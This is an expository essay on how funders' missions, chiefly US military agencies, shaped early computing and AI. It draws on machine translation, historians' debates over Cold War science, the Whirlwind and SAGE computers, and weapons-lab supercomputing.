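# How a funder's mission shapes the goals and design assumptions built into AI systems

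## Who paid for AI, and what counts as a lasting mark

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning, learning and understanding language. The work needs expensive computers and skilled people, and for most of its history researchers have depended on others to pay for it. In the United States, where the field got its name, the military and its agencies paid for much of the early research. Companies now pay for most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and governments fund AI for reasons of national policy.

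Every such funder has a mission, the purpose for which it gives money, such as getting warning of an attack for an air force or developing products to sell for a company. Historians and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether those purposes end up in the technology. A machine built to track bombers obviously reflects its funder's purpose. It would be more surprising if a program that a hospital uses today still took for granted something that an intelligence agency wanted in 1960. A lasting mark is a feature that can be traced to a funder's mission, would probably look different under another funder, and remains after the funding ends.

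### Where the money came from

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer in the United States, and the machine's first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the government funded roughly three-quarters of the computer field before 1960, mainly because of Cold War defence needs. This spending had reached $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, which was modest compared with spending on missiles and aircraft. But federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and for about 35 per cent of it as late as 1963.

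AI started with private money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month summer workshop on "artificial intelligence", the first known use of the phrase. The foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Its officer Robert Morison called this a "modest gamble" in a letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center. The grant covered the academics who met at Dartmouth in 1956, while IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation supported their own people. RAND was a research institute that had depended on Air Force contracts, so the workshop also had indirect military support. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to report on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. According to the National Research Council, the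 Air Force had paid for almost all of that work through RAND.

Much larger sums followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) within the Defense Department in 1958, and the agency opened an office for computing research in 1962. By 1965 that office had $15 million, far more than the older military research offices could spend on computing, and its managers had unusual freedom in choosing whom to fund. The agency provided most American funding for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Federal spending on computer science research as a whole rose from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, by the National Research Council's count, and the government provided the vast majority of universities' research money in the field.

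Companies took over AI research late, even though the computer industry could support itself by the mid-1960s and IBM had opened a large research centre in 1961. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM on AI's beginnings, describes AI researchers as mainly university employees until the recent boom at firms such as Google and Facebook.

### From a purpose to a design

A budget does not design anything. People make decisions with it, and a mission can reach a machine through five kinds of decision.

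The plainest mark a funder leaves is its choice of projects. IBM had helped to start AI, and one of its engineers, Nathaniel Rochester, co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal with three others. But an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company became less interested. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, defended AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, the equipment commanders use to follow events and give orders.

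Funders also write specifications. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, commissioned a supercomputer called LARC. The terms of the competition required transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which advanced the technology before anyone had built the machine.

Tests can shape a project just as strongly. In December 1962 a committee of Air Force advisers called for a translation system that could handle at least 100,000 words of Russian a day, a target that a team could meet even if nobody read the translations.

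Equipment and data matter because researchers work with what they have. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civil agency, noticed in the 1950s that American academics outside defence work had little access to computers, and by 1970 it had committed $66 million to campus computing centres. Newell and Simon had not needed to wait for such funding because their program ran on an Air Force-funded machine at RAND. Data also influences what researchers build, as when a team that receives Russian technical papers builds a dictionary of Russian technical terms.

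A funder can also leave a mark through training. The System Development Corporation, a spin-off from RAND, wrote the software for the SAGE air-defence network and taught programming on a scale that no university then matched. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 employees, of whom 6,000 had left for other businesses. Those who left presumably took their working habits with them, though a headcount cannot show which habits those were.

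A mission that arrives by any of these routes can leave a mark on the questions a field thinks worth solving, the architecture of a system (how its parts fit together), the measures of success, and the assumptions about who will use the system or what it is for. A design assumption is something designers take for granted about a system's users, setting or task, such as that the users will be experts who can work with rough output. An implicit objective is an aim that training or testing rewards although nobody states it as the goal. For example, volume becomes an implicit objective when a sponsor who wants to understand Soviet science measures output in words per day.

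A funder's mark on hardware is the easiest to find and probably the least durable, since engineers replace hardware. A way of measuring performance, or an assumption about who the user is, can pass from one system to the next without anyone deciding to keep it.

### Telling a mark from a coincidence

Military agencies paid for so much early computing that almost anything in the field can be traced back to a defence contract. That link alone proves very little about a funder's lasting mark, so a claim of one has to pass three tests.

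The best evidence that a feature came from the funder is a contract, specification, letter or solicitation (a funder's published call for research proposals) in which the funder asks for it. Researchers' own proposals are weaker evidence, because people who need money describe their work in the funder's terms. Changing the description without changing the work is relabelling. ARPA's Project MAC, which paid for shared interactive computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1963, was justified to military readers in terms of command and control, but Licklider's own goal was a new way of thinking about computing in general.

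A grant does not by itself count as a lasting mark. Pyati argues in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* that the ideas behind today's military AI, including neural networks, came from curiosity-driven university research with no clear military use in view. Pyati writes for an association of research universities, which has an interest in that account, and the same article credits the Defense Department with sustained support for some of the people involved. The two claims are compatible, because an agency can pay for an idea without shaping it.

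No one can directly test whether a different funder would have led to a different AI system. The closest comparison is with a second team that worked on the same problem for a different customer, but the teams will also differ in date, equipment and talent, any of which may explain the result.

Magnetic-core memory outlasted the military funding that produced it. Engineers at MIT developed it for Whirlwind, a computer that the Navy and then the Air Force paid for, because tracking aircraft in real time required faster and more reliable storage. Core memory displaced every other kind and remained dominant until 1973. It passes the tests of tracing and survival but probably fails the one about other funders, since banks and airlines also needed fast, dependable memory. Core memory is therefore a lasting contribution from military funding, but a poor example of a military purpose persisting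 in a design.

### Russian into English, English into French

Machine translation is a good problem for trying the tests, because governments with quite different needs paid for it within about twenty years of each other.

In the United States, defence and intelligence agencies were the main customers. By 1965 the Defense Department had spent $11.9 million on translation research, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) $1.3 million and the NSF $6.6 million, according to *Language and Machines* (1966). This was the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences had formed to advise those three funders. In *ALPAC*, a historical re-reading of the report, Hutchins (1996) estimates that American translation research received closer to $12 million to $13 million. The committee's total of about $20 million included conferences, research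 abroad and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment.

The agencies wanted to read Soviet science and technology, so the systems they paid for turned Russian technical prose into English. Even the small demonstration that Georgetown University and IBM gave in 1954 included sentences about TNT, dynamite and the price of crude oil. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio had its 100,000-word system fully running by February 1964, and that summer it averaged 103,146 Russian words per working day.

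The output reflects assumptions about who would read it. Where a Russian word had two meanings, the Air Force program sometimes printed both, so a list of plants in an article on space biology included "onion/bow". A rival program left untranslated words in capital letters. A biologist on an intelligence staff could work out the meaning, and the Air Force employed editors to correct the text. But some of the flaws came from poor translation, not from a funder's requirements.

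The Canadian government gave special priority to working in both English and French, and its Translation Bureau's annual load grew from 73 million words in 1968–69 to 276 million in 1981–82 (Macklovitch, 1984). In May 1975 the Bureau commissioned a research group at the University of Montreal to build a system to translate weather forecasts. In *The METEO System*, Thouin (1982) credits the idea to a translator in the Bureau's weather section, who noticed that the bulletins were repetitive and narrow in scope.

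METEO went into service on 25 May 1977 with a grammar written specially for the clipped, verbless sentences of forecasts. If a sentence contained an unknown word or an ambiguous construction, the program sent the whole sentence to a human translator rather than offering a partial translation or a list of alternatives. About 80 per cent of the text needed no such help. The finished French went out by telex to subscribers, with no editor to catch a wrong guess. Thouin adds that translators, who had rarely lasted six months in the weather section, now stayed for years, a gain that appears nowhere in the American accounts.

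ALPAC's survey of practice abroad adds two more customers to the comparison.

| Funder | Languages | Texts | What the machine produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Russian into English | Scientific and technical papers | A rough full translation for editors to correct |
| West German armed forces | English into German | Technical documents | A glossary of the difficult terms in each text |
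| European Coal and Steel Community | French, Dutch, Italian and German | The Community's documents | Stored sentences that showed a term in context |
| Canada's Translation Bureau | English into French | Weather bulletins | A finished sentence, or a request for human help |

In every row the languages match the customer's needs, which is good evidence that another funder would have chosen different ones. Whether the money was military or civil explains much less, since the West German armed forces and a coal and steel authority each bought a modest aid for human translators. To predict a design, one has to know what the particular customer wanted done, not just whether it was military.

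The case that the funder's mission left a mark on architecture is weaker still. Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, explains that by 1973 the Montreal group had an experimental system for general English, but it had so many rules that no computer could hold the whole program in working memory, so the group turned to a restricted kind of text. The group had also started some fifteen years after the first American, British and Soviet teams and could learn from their mistakes. When it moved on to aircraft maintenance manuals, only a little over half of the material passed through the system, and the result cost more than 18 cents a word after revision, against 14.5 cents for human translation. METEO's clean output owed a great deal to the narrowness of weather prose, and it is hard to say how much the funder's mission contributed.

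The remaining test is whether a project survives the loss of its original funding. METEO could not yet be judged this way in the early 1980s, because the Bureau that had commissioned it was still running it. The American projects could, because they had lost their funding, and ALPAC had much to do with that. The committee accepted two grounds for supporting research on language processing: intellectual interest broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or a clear promise of lower costs, better performance or an operational need met. It decided that the second had motivated much of the work, and judged machine translation by that standard.

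The case for machine translation failed on those terms. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. In a reading test on physics papers, people who read raw machine output worked 21 per cent more slowly and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. The Air Force's edited machine output cost more than better translations from that government service. ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended funding linguistics as a science and practical improvements to translation, including aids for human translators.

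Large-scale American funding then stopped for about two decades, though Hutchins warns against attributing this to the committee alone. Georgetown's project had received nothing after 1963 and Harvard's had ended in 1964, while the University of Texas carried on until 1975. Georgetown's Russian-to-English system outlasted its grants. A version was still running at a European atomic research centre in Italy when the committee collected its samples, and a former member of the project had built a related program that became a forerunner of SYSTRAN, a commercial translation system. It is doubtful that the mission survived with the software, since a company can take over a program and adapt it to other languages.

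The committee's yardstick is a stronger candidate for a lasting mark. The committee had judged translation by the needs of American agencies that read Russian, and ignored commerce and every other language. Hutchins argues that its evaluation experiment influenced many later ones, and that its narrow view reinforced an insular focus on English, which held back American work on other languages while Europe and Japan moved ahead. Both effects lasted well beyond the grants. The second test is again the difficult one, because English already accounted for 76 per cent of the papers in a sample from *Physics Abstracts* that the committee cited, and American researchers might have neglected other languages regardless of who funded them.

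## The historians' debate over military money and science

Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s over what American scientists would have studied if someone other than the military had funded them. Physics depended on defence money even more heavily than computing did, and historians have measured that dependence in detail.

In *Behind Quantum Electronics*, Forman (1987) argued that military patronage changed the character of American physics as well as its size. Quantum electronics is the branch of physics behind the laser. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through the article's main figures in a lecture. Funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though the United States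 had set up a civilian alternative, the NSF, in 1950.

Both percentages include spending by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as military funding. This is reasonable because the commission, though nominally civilian, was responsible for the nuclear weapons complex. But the figures show only who paid, not what the funder wanted from any particular experiment.

If military money changed the content of physics, it probably did so through selection. Physicists who wanted to work on the new scale had to go to a defence agency. They could usually propose their own projects, which gave them what Forman called "the illusion of autonomy", but the agencies decided which proposals to support, and work useful to the military had a better chance. Forman concluded that physicists claimed their research was fundamental when it had "merely instrumental significance to their military patrons". This kind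 of selection requires no orders, so a historian could read every contract and find no instruction to change the direction of research.

### Distortion or diversification

Three years later Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, accepted that defence agencies had been the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but drew a different conclusion. Both particle physics and fields with direct military uses, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics, flourished under their patronage, and Kevles called the result a diversification of physics. According to Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Kevles also believed that most physicists welcomed the change and were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began.

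Wolfe recalls in *Defending Cold War Science* that Forman wrote of the "distorting" effects of military funding. The word implies that physics had a proper course and that military money pushed it off. But historians have no record of American physics without the Cold War, and no example of physics free of any patron's influence to compare it with. Physicists needed patrons before 1940 too, and universities, foundations and companies all have purposes of their own.

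That is a good objection to the word "distortion", but a much weaker one to the claim that a different patron would have bought different physics, because testing that claim only requires comparing real patrons. The contentment of most physicists is also weak evidence against Forman, since people under an illusion of autonomy would be content too. The success of particle physics is harder for him to explain, because a patron who cared only about useful results had little reason to pay for it.

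Stanford University's two-mile electron accelerator is the clearest example. The Office of Naval Research had already paid for a series of smaller accelerators at Stanford when, in April 1957, the university asked three federal agencies to fund a machine that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Wang found in the archives that the proposal justified public funding almost entirely by the machine's value to particle physics. Stanford's physicists privately hoped that the Navy would sponsor it, because the Navy tended to leave universities alone, whereas scientists complained of micromanagement and red tape at the AEC. President Eisenhower questioned why the military was paying for accelerators. But after Sputnik his science advisers backed the machine for its scientific merits and for national prestige, and in 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for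 $100 million.

The accelerator served the Cold War by showing that the United States could lead the world in science, though no one expected it to lead to a weapon. A machine built to impress could also be exactly the machine that physicists wanted. The case falls mostly after the years that Forman and Kevles studied, so it cannot settle their disagreement about the early 1950s. It does suggest that a defence mission covers more than military equipment.

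Another reason the AEC funded physics with no obvious use was that it wanted a reserve of trained people, which it could get without caring much which particles they studied. In *Cold War Classroom*, the slides for the same lecture, Kaiser (2020) quotes a July 1951 memo in which the commission calculated how many accelerators to build from the number of physicists eager to use them. At five physicists per machine, it needed to build two a year for as long as "the international situation remains roughly as at present". In 1948 the commission had overruled its own advisers, who thought science needed only one large accelerator, and built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. In 1953 three-quarters of the physicists who had completed doctorates with its support took jobs with it.

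Military money evidently supported a good deal of physics that had no military use, which weakens Forman's argument. But the Atomic Energy Commission's interest in manpower was also a mission, and its effect on how universities taught strengthens his argument.

### Crowded classrooms and quantum mechanics

Kaiser calls Forman's analysis one-dimensional because it goes straight from budgets to ideas and leaves out the institutions in which people learn physics. His example is the teaching of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale. In the 1930s American students had to discuss what the theory meant, including whether it had done away with strict cause and effect. Doctoral students at the California Institute of Technology kept notebooks of the questions they were asked in oral exams, and in the early 1950s, when examiners wanted standard calculations instead, one complained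 that the time spent on "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been wasted.

Several obvious explanations do not fit the evidence. The puzzles were still unsolved, and physicists outside the United States continued to work on them. Some veterans of the wartime weapons projects went home and taught the subject as philosophically as before, so war work did not always push physicists toward pure calculation. The way a department taught quantum mechanics did not correlate with the jobs its students later took.

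Class size fits the evidence much better. Kaiser compared lecture notes from graduate courses of the mid-1950s. Classes that kept the philosophy averaged about 13 students, and interpretive material took up about 13 per cent of their notes. Classes that had largely dropped it averaged about 39 students, and interpretive material took up under 3 per cent. Western European universities, which had little enrolment pressure after the war, still used textbooks with long philosophical sections. In Canada and Britain, enrolment grew much as it did in the United States, and the textbooks were similar to American ones. Kaiser says the numbers are rough, but the explanation is plausible because an essay on the meaning of the uncertainty principle takes far longer to mark than a calculation.

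Government policy helped fill those classrooms. After the war, the number of American physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 provided about $1 billion in aid, restricted to subjects Congress considered relevant to defence. The teaching had already changed by then, so the act can help explain only why classes stayed large.

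Philosophy seems to have dropped out of quantum mechanics teaching because universities were training so many physicists so quickly, and it came back when enrolments collapsed around 1970. There is no sign that any defence official wanted less of it. Kaiser and several research assistants went through the 6,261 problems in American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1978. Problems that required a written discussion made up about 10 per cent during the boom and almost half in books published soon after the bust. A national purpose had changed the content of a science in a way nobody planned, but the change did not outlast the conditions that caused it.

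### What the Navy left unstudied

A funder can also affect a science by ignoring some questions. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) examined American oceanography, whose main patron during the Cold War was the US Navy. In their review of the book, Watkins and Ohnesorge quote its aim of determining "whether Navy patronage affected the content of the scientific work" and report that its short answer is yes.

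The Navy needed to know the shape of the seafloor and the properties of the water submarines travelled through. Research in those areas transformed the understanding of plate tectonics and deep-ocean circulation. Sea life mattered less to the Navy. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of Frederick Aldrich, a marine scientist who proposed in 1965 to study giant deep-sea animals from Alvin, a Navy-funded research submersible. His proposal could have let people see those animals much sooner than they did.

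It is harder to show that military funding caused a gap in research than that it led to a discovery, because every science leaves most things unstudied, whoever pays. Aldrich's proposal is good evidence because the question, the scientist and the vessel all existed in 1965. Even a handful of such cases would need to be compared with research elsewhere, ideally in a country where a fisheries ministry or a civilian academy paid for the ships. It is similarly hard to show that military funding caused the neglect of languages other than Russian in American machine translation.

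Oreskes's argument could be true even if the Navy's oceanographers made no mistakes, because a map of the seafloor can be accurate whatever the reason for making it. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, a survey of newer research by historians, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) found that military patronage made many kinds of research possible without determining their conclusions. One military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and reported that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Game theory, which researchers had developed to study war, became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology. Funders therefore seem to have more control over the questions than over the answers, and little control over how other people later use the results.

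Wolfe also warns that historians who follow military money mostly learn about fields that interested the military, and may overestimate how much of science that money affected. Contracts cannot explain why officials believed that pure science would help to win the Cold War. The warning applies to the history of computing too, since defence agencies kept plentiful records of the projects they paid for and few of those they never considered.

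Funders may also shape how scientists organise their work. *Science and Technology in the Global Cold War* (Oreskes and Krige, 2014), a collection of studies from several countries, describes government and military patrons imposing methods based on projects, teams and security restrictions. It describes the same pattern well beyond weapons research, in agriculture, biomedicine and computer science.

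### Edwards on computers and minds

The historian Paul Edwards made the fullest case for military influence on computing. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that computers and American Cold War strategy developed together. The closed world of the title is a picture of the globe as a single system that the United States could watch and control from the centre with advanced technology. Computers made such control look practical, and the demand for it affected computers in turn, "even at the level of design".

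The chapter opens with Igloo White, an Air Force operation that ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly $1 billion a year. Sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings detected noise, heat and movement on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Computers in Thailand calculated where the traffic was heading, guided aircraft to the right square on the map, and could release the bombs. The Air Force said it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. But a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the previous year's claims alone exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings and bags of urine.

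Igloo White shows how computers could encourage a belief in central control that events on the ground did not justify. It is weak evidence that military needs shaped computer design, because its computers were IBM 360/65s, a commercial model. The argument about design depends more on earlier machines, such as those of the air-defence network SAGE, which had to respond to radar signals as they arrived.

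Edwards's separate argument about psychology and AI is that projects for the Second World War and the Cold War helped form the view of the mind as an information processor. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards (1995) traces this view to the military's aims of automating tasks in which people made mistakes and fitting people into weapons. An anti-aircraft gun and its human operator work as one system, so an engineer who wants to improve it needs to describe both in the same terms. Psychologists similarly studied people in military communications as components between a transmitter and a receiver. Once they had described what these components did with information, they could apply the description to thought in general, without reference to any particular device, and by that description a program could think in the same sense as a person.

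The Logic Theorist only partly fits this history, because the Air Force paid for it but had no particular need for proofs in logic. The idea of a thinking machine also had other sources. Edwards discusses the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation. Turing published it in a philosophy journal, and its argument does not involve weapons. Military projects gave supporters of the information-processing view jobs and computers, and probably helped spread the view. It is much less certain whether psychologists and computer scientists would have reached it without military projects.

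Edwards calls the process that connects funders to researchers "mutual orientation", in which each side shapes the other's aims. Relabelling leaves the work unchanged, but in mutual orientation the proposal affects what both sides want. To write it, the scientist has to think of a military use. Officers who had never imagined that use begin to want it and ask for it in their next contract, and by then the scientist may believe in it too.

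The view that funders and researchers influence each other is more realistic than one in which the funder commands and the researcher obeys. It also explains how a military purpose could enter a design that engineers proposed themselves. But almost any long working relationship involves some influence in both directions, so finding some proves little. Historians can test the idea when letters and plans are dated, because they can then see whether a design changed after its makers took up a military problem.

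### The company that tried to sell the closed world

Haigh (2002), in *Lost In Translation*, tested whether the outlook that Edwards describes spread from the military to American business. At first sight it did, because managers and computer salesmen in the 1960s talked constantly of the "total system", a computer system that would run the payroll and give executives up-to-date forecasts for the whole company. Many cited military projects as proof that it could be done.

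The System Development Corporation, which had written the software for SAGE, called itself "The Total Systems Company" on its letterhead. In 1959 it invited specialists from large companies to a conference and offered to do for management what it had done for air defence. Haigh calls the result "a damp squib". One of the corporation's researchers wanted to discover fundamental laws of management through laboratory experiments, starting with computer simulations. H. Ford Dickie of General Electric preferred smaller projects that would be useful sooner. Warren Alberts of United Airlines disliked the word "control" and suggested "information" instead, arguing that managers ride on the missile rather than directing it from a bombproof room.

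Haigh found that the real promoters of total systems were specialists in office procedures, who had spent years designing forms and writing manuals and wanted more authority. The language of missiles and air defence helped them get it. No company managed to build the grand system they described, but they gained influence over corporate computing. This was relabelling in the opposite direction, with civilians describing their own ambitions in military terms.

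The episode is evidence against the idea that civilians readily adopted a military outlook along with the technology. It also means that military vocabulary in a civilian document is poor evidence of military influence on the work itself. It does not settle whether the military influenced the design of civilian computers, since a company could ignore SAGE's lessons for management and still buy machines based partly on its hardware.

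### What each account predicts

The disagreements are easier to test when historians specify what they would expect to find in the records of a field such as AI if each account were true.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forman: patronage changes the character of research | Work moves towards the patron's practical needs as the patron's share of funding rises, even when researchers choose their own projects | The same mix of topics in a comparable field or country with little military money |
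| Kevles: patronage diversifies research | New branches appear and the older ones continue to grow | Older lines of work shrink while the total budget rises |
| Oreskes: patronage leaves gaps | Feasible work outside the mission waits for years, then begins when another funder arrives | The same gaps under funders with different needs |
| Edwards: strategy and computing shape each other | Designs change after researchers take up a military problem, and officers' requests change after they see what researchers can do | Designs that were complete before any military contact, or that commercial teams reached independently |
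| Kaiser: institutions carry the influence | Content follows conditions such as class size and equipment, and changes back when they do | Different content in similar institutions whose funders differ |

Some of these accounts are compatible. A field can grow in every branch, as Kevles found, and still have the gaps that Oreskes describes. Forman's and Kaiser's accounts conflict more directly, and comparing two laboratories of similar size and equipment but with different sponsors would help to decide between them. If their research differed in ways that matched the sponsors' needs, that would support Forman's account. If it did not, a laboratory's size would probably matter more than its sponsor.

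## Archival cases from air defence and weapons design

The Whirlwind computer at MIT is a good case for checking Edwards's account against dates. In *Project Whirlwind*, Redmond and Smith (1975) studied its engineers' notebooks and its sponsors' minutes.

### A flight simulator becomes a computer

In 1944 the Navy needed a new ground trainer for each model of warplane. Captain Luis de Florez, who ran its programme of training devices, wanted a single machine that instructors could set to behave like any model. Engineers at MIT wanted the machine so that a pilot could try out an aircraft that existed only as wind-tunnel data. Jay Forrester, a graduate student in electrical engineering, took charge of the work. In June 1945 the Navy committed to a plan that MIT had priced at about $875,000 over eighteen months.

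A simulator has to solve the equations of an aircraft's motion in real time, meaning as fast as the aircraft itself would respond. If the pilot moves the stick and the cockpit tilts too late, the test is worthless. Forrester's group first tried an analog computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as a voltage or the position of a shaft. The electromechanical parts were slow, and errors built up when the engineers connected many of them. In *Dr. Jay Forrester*, an oral history interview recorded by Garrelick (1994), Forrester recalled that nobody could be sure whether such a machine was solving the problem or only showing the effects of its own quirks.

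The alternative came from Perry Crawford, another MIT student, whose 1942 master's thesis had described how digital arithmetic could direct anti-aircraft guns. After talking to Crawford in the autumn of 1945, Forrester switched to a digital design. By about 1947 the group had also decided to process all the digits of a number at once, because simpler machines that processed them one at a time were too slow.

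The demand for speed therefore began with the simulator, several years before the project turned to air defence. It came from a military contract, but a civilian aircraft manufacturer that wanted to put a pilot in the simulator would have needed the same speed.

### An expensive machine without a use

MIT never built the simulator, and the computer grew into a much larger project. For the 1949 financial year, MIT requested $1.5 million from the Office of Naval Research, which had taken over as sponsor. Edwards explained in the public lecture *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998) that this would have used about 80 per cent of the office's mathematics budget. The project received $1.2 million and a warning to produce results soon.

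In December 1949 a panel of three experts from industry reported to the Defense Department on the computers that the armed services were paying for. There were about thirteen, and Whirlwind accounted for roughly 27 per cent of their estimated total cost of $10 million. The panel praised Whirlwind's staff but could see no "suitable end use" for the machine. It recommended that spending on completing Whirlwind stop if the Navy could not find one. But it also complained that the department was doing too little about real-time computing, which was Whirlwind's main purpose.

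The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Air Force asked George Valley, a physicist at MIT, to find a better defence against bombers. On 6 March 1950, Navy officials and MIT's administrators agreed to limit funding for MIT's Whirlwind computer to $250,000 for the coming year. Valley joined them later that day and suggested that the Air Force would add about $500,000 if MIT used the computer for air defence experiments. When the panel members revised their report that spring, they decided that Whirlwind now had an objective important enough to justify its cost. Much of the machine had been running since the previous autumn, so the Air Force was adopting an existing design.

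Forrester and his deputy, Robert Everett, had been suggesting military uses for some time. By 1948 they had written two reports on how a digital computer could combine information from ships, submarines and aircraft during a naval operation, but these had failed to impress the Navy. The group also drew up a fifteen-year plan, estimated to cost $2 billion, for military computers in air traffic control, missile guidance, logistics, gunnery and command. Forrester told Garrelick that he proposed to Valley what he had already proposed to the Navy. The Computer History Museum's speaker profile *Paul Edwards* quotes Edwards's conclusion that "the initiative lay with scientists and engineers".

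This is strong evidence against the idea that officers wrote the requirements and engineers followed them, but much weaker evidence that the engineers' ideas were independent of their funder. A group that needed over a million dollars a year from a military office had a strong incentive to think of military uses, although Forrester had also looked at insurance calculations. Crawford had moved to de Florez's division of the Navy in 1945 and spent the following years promoting digital computers there, so the idea of a combat computer did not come from only one side of the contract. The episode fits what Edwards calls mutual orientation better than either command or relabelling.

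### Computing without a pause

If a scientific computer breaks down, its users can rerun the calculation the next day, but an air-defence computer has to track aircraft that keep moving while technicians look for the fault. Forrester's group therefore put unusual effort into reliability. According to Forrester, the engineers raised the life of vacuum tubes from about 500 hours to about 500,000 by finding out why they failed. The group also devised a checking system that found deteriorating components before they caused errors.

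Memory was the other weak point. Whirlwind stored numbers as spots of electric charge inside cathode-ray tubes, which were expensive, short-lived and unreliable. Mercury delay lines, which stored digits as pulses travelling along a tube, were reliable but slow, because the computer could wait a thousandth of a second for a pulse to reach the far end.

In 1947 Forrester thought of a grid of memory cells in which the computer would select a cell by activating the two wires that crossed at it. The glow lamps he considered for the cells changed their behaviour with age and temperature, so he set the idea aside. In 1949 he saw advertisements for a magnetic material that German engineers had used in tank turrets. A small ring, or core, of such material stays magnetised in either of two directions, so it can store one binary digit. Its magnetisation reverses only when current flows through both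 wires at once, so the computer can change one core without changing the others.

Making core memory reliable took about three more years. Kenneth Olsen, a research assistant, and Norman Taylor, the chief engineer, took about nine months to build a whole computer to test it, and core memory then replaced the storage tubes in Whirlwind. According to Earnest and colleagues, someone at RCA, an electronics company, invented core memory at around the same time. That makes it even more likely that the industry would have had core memory without an air-defence contract.

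In a demonstration, Whirlwind used radar data on a bomber to calculate an interception course, then sent the course by radio to a fighter's autopilot. This helped persuade the Air Force to build SAGE. At each SAGE direction centre, a pair of computers processed signals from a network of radars and displayed aircraft as tracks on screens. Officers decided which aircraft were hostile and assigned fighters to intercept them. Whirlwind's engineers had developed a light gun, which a person held against the screen to select a point, much as people now use a mouse. The design was based on the assumption that the user would sit in front of the machine and act immediately on what it displayed, whereas most computers of the time were calculators for scientists, who could wait for an answer.

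The Air Force could have ended up with a very different machine from SAGE for the same air-defence mission. A team at the University of Michigan offered the Air Force a largely analog system that it said it could design and install for $300 million. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital*, Rozee (2015) found that the Michigan system suited the Air Force's needs and traditions, while many officers distrusted SAGE. The Air Force supported both projects for two or three years and then cancelled Michigan's.

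Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, offers an explanation from the sociology of organisations. In large bureaucracies, problems and solutions can arise separately and join by accident. Forrester had a computer with no accepted use, and Valley needed one for air defence. SAGE's later history also suggests that more than military need kept it going. The December 1955 plan was for 46 direction centres, but the Air Force built only 22 installations and had closed five before the last one opened in 1963. By then the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

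Real-time, interactive computing outlasted SAGE's mission. IBM, which built the SAGE computers, later used the technology in SABRE, a seat-reservation system for American Airlines. The technology's origins are also fairly easy to trace, since the requirement for speed came from the simulator contract and much of the work on reliability came from the engineers' plans for combat. But SABRE shows that it was useful to civilian customers too, so another funder would probably have wanted something similar eventually. Whirlwind cost about $5 million, when other computers typically cost from $100,000 to $700,000, and it is hard to think of a civilian customer who would have paid that in 1949. The military mission probably affected when this kind of computing arrived more than what form it took.

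### Two ways to calculate an explosion

The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were better placed to influence a design, because they knew what they wanted to compute and had expert staff who could work with manufacturers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a study, first published in 1991, of how far the laboratories' needs had affected the internal structure of supercomputers.

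Weapons designers can learn about a nuclear explosion by setting one off or by calculating what would happen. The United States carried out about 40 tests a year in the 1960s but never more than 20 a year after 1971, so designers came to depend on calculation.

A mesh calculation divides space into small cells and works out how quantities such as temperature and pressure change in each cell over a series of short time steps. With 50 divisions along each side, a two-dimensional mesh has 2,500 cells. A program of the early 1960s needed about 200 arithmetic operations per cell, or 500,000 per step. A three-dimensional mesh with the same divisions has 125,000 cells, and a program of about 1990 needed some 20,000 operations per cell, or 2.5 billion per step. Halving the width of these cells multiplies their number by eight, so designers could always use a faster machine.

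A mesh calculation does much the same arithmetic in every cell, so it suits a vector computer, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The hardware works as a pipeline, starting on the next pair of numbers before it has finished the previous pair.

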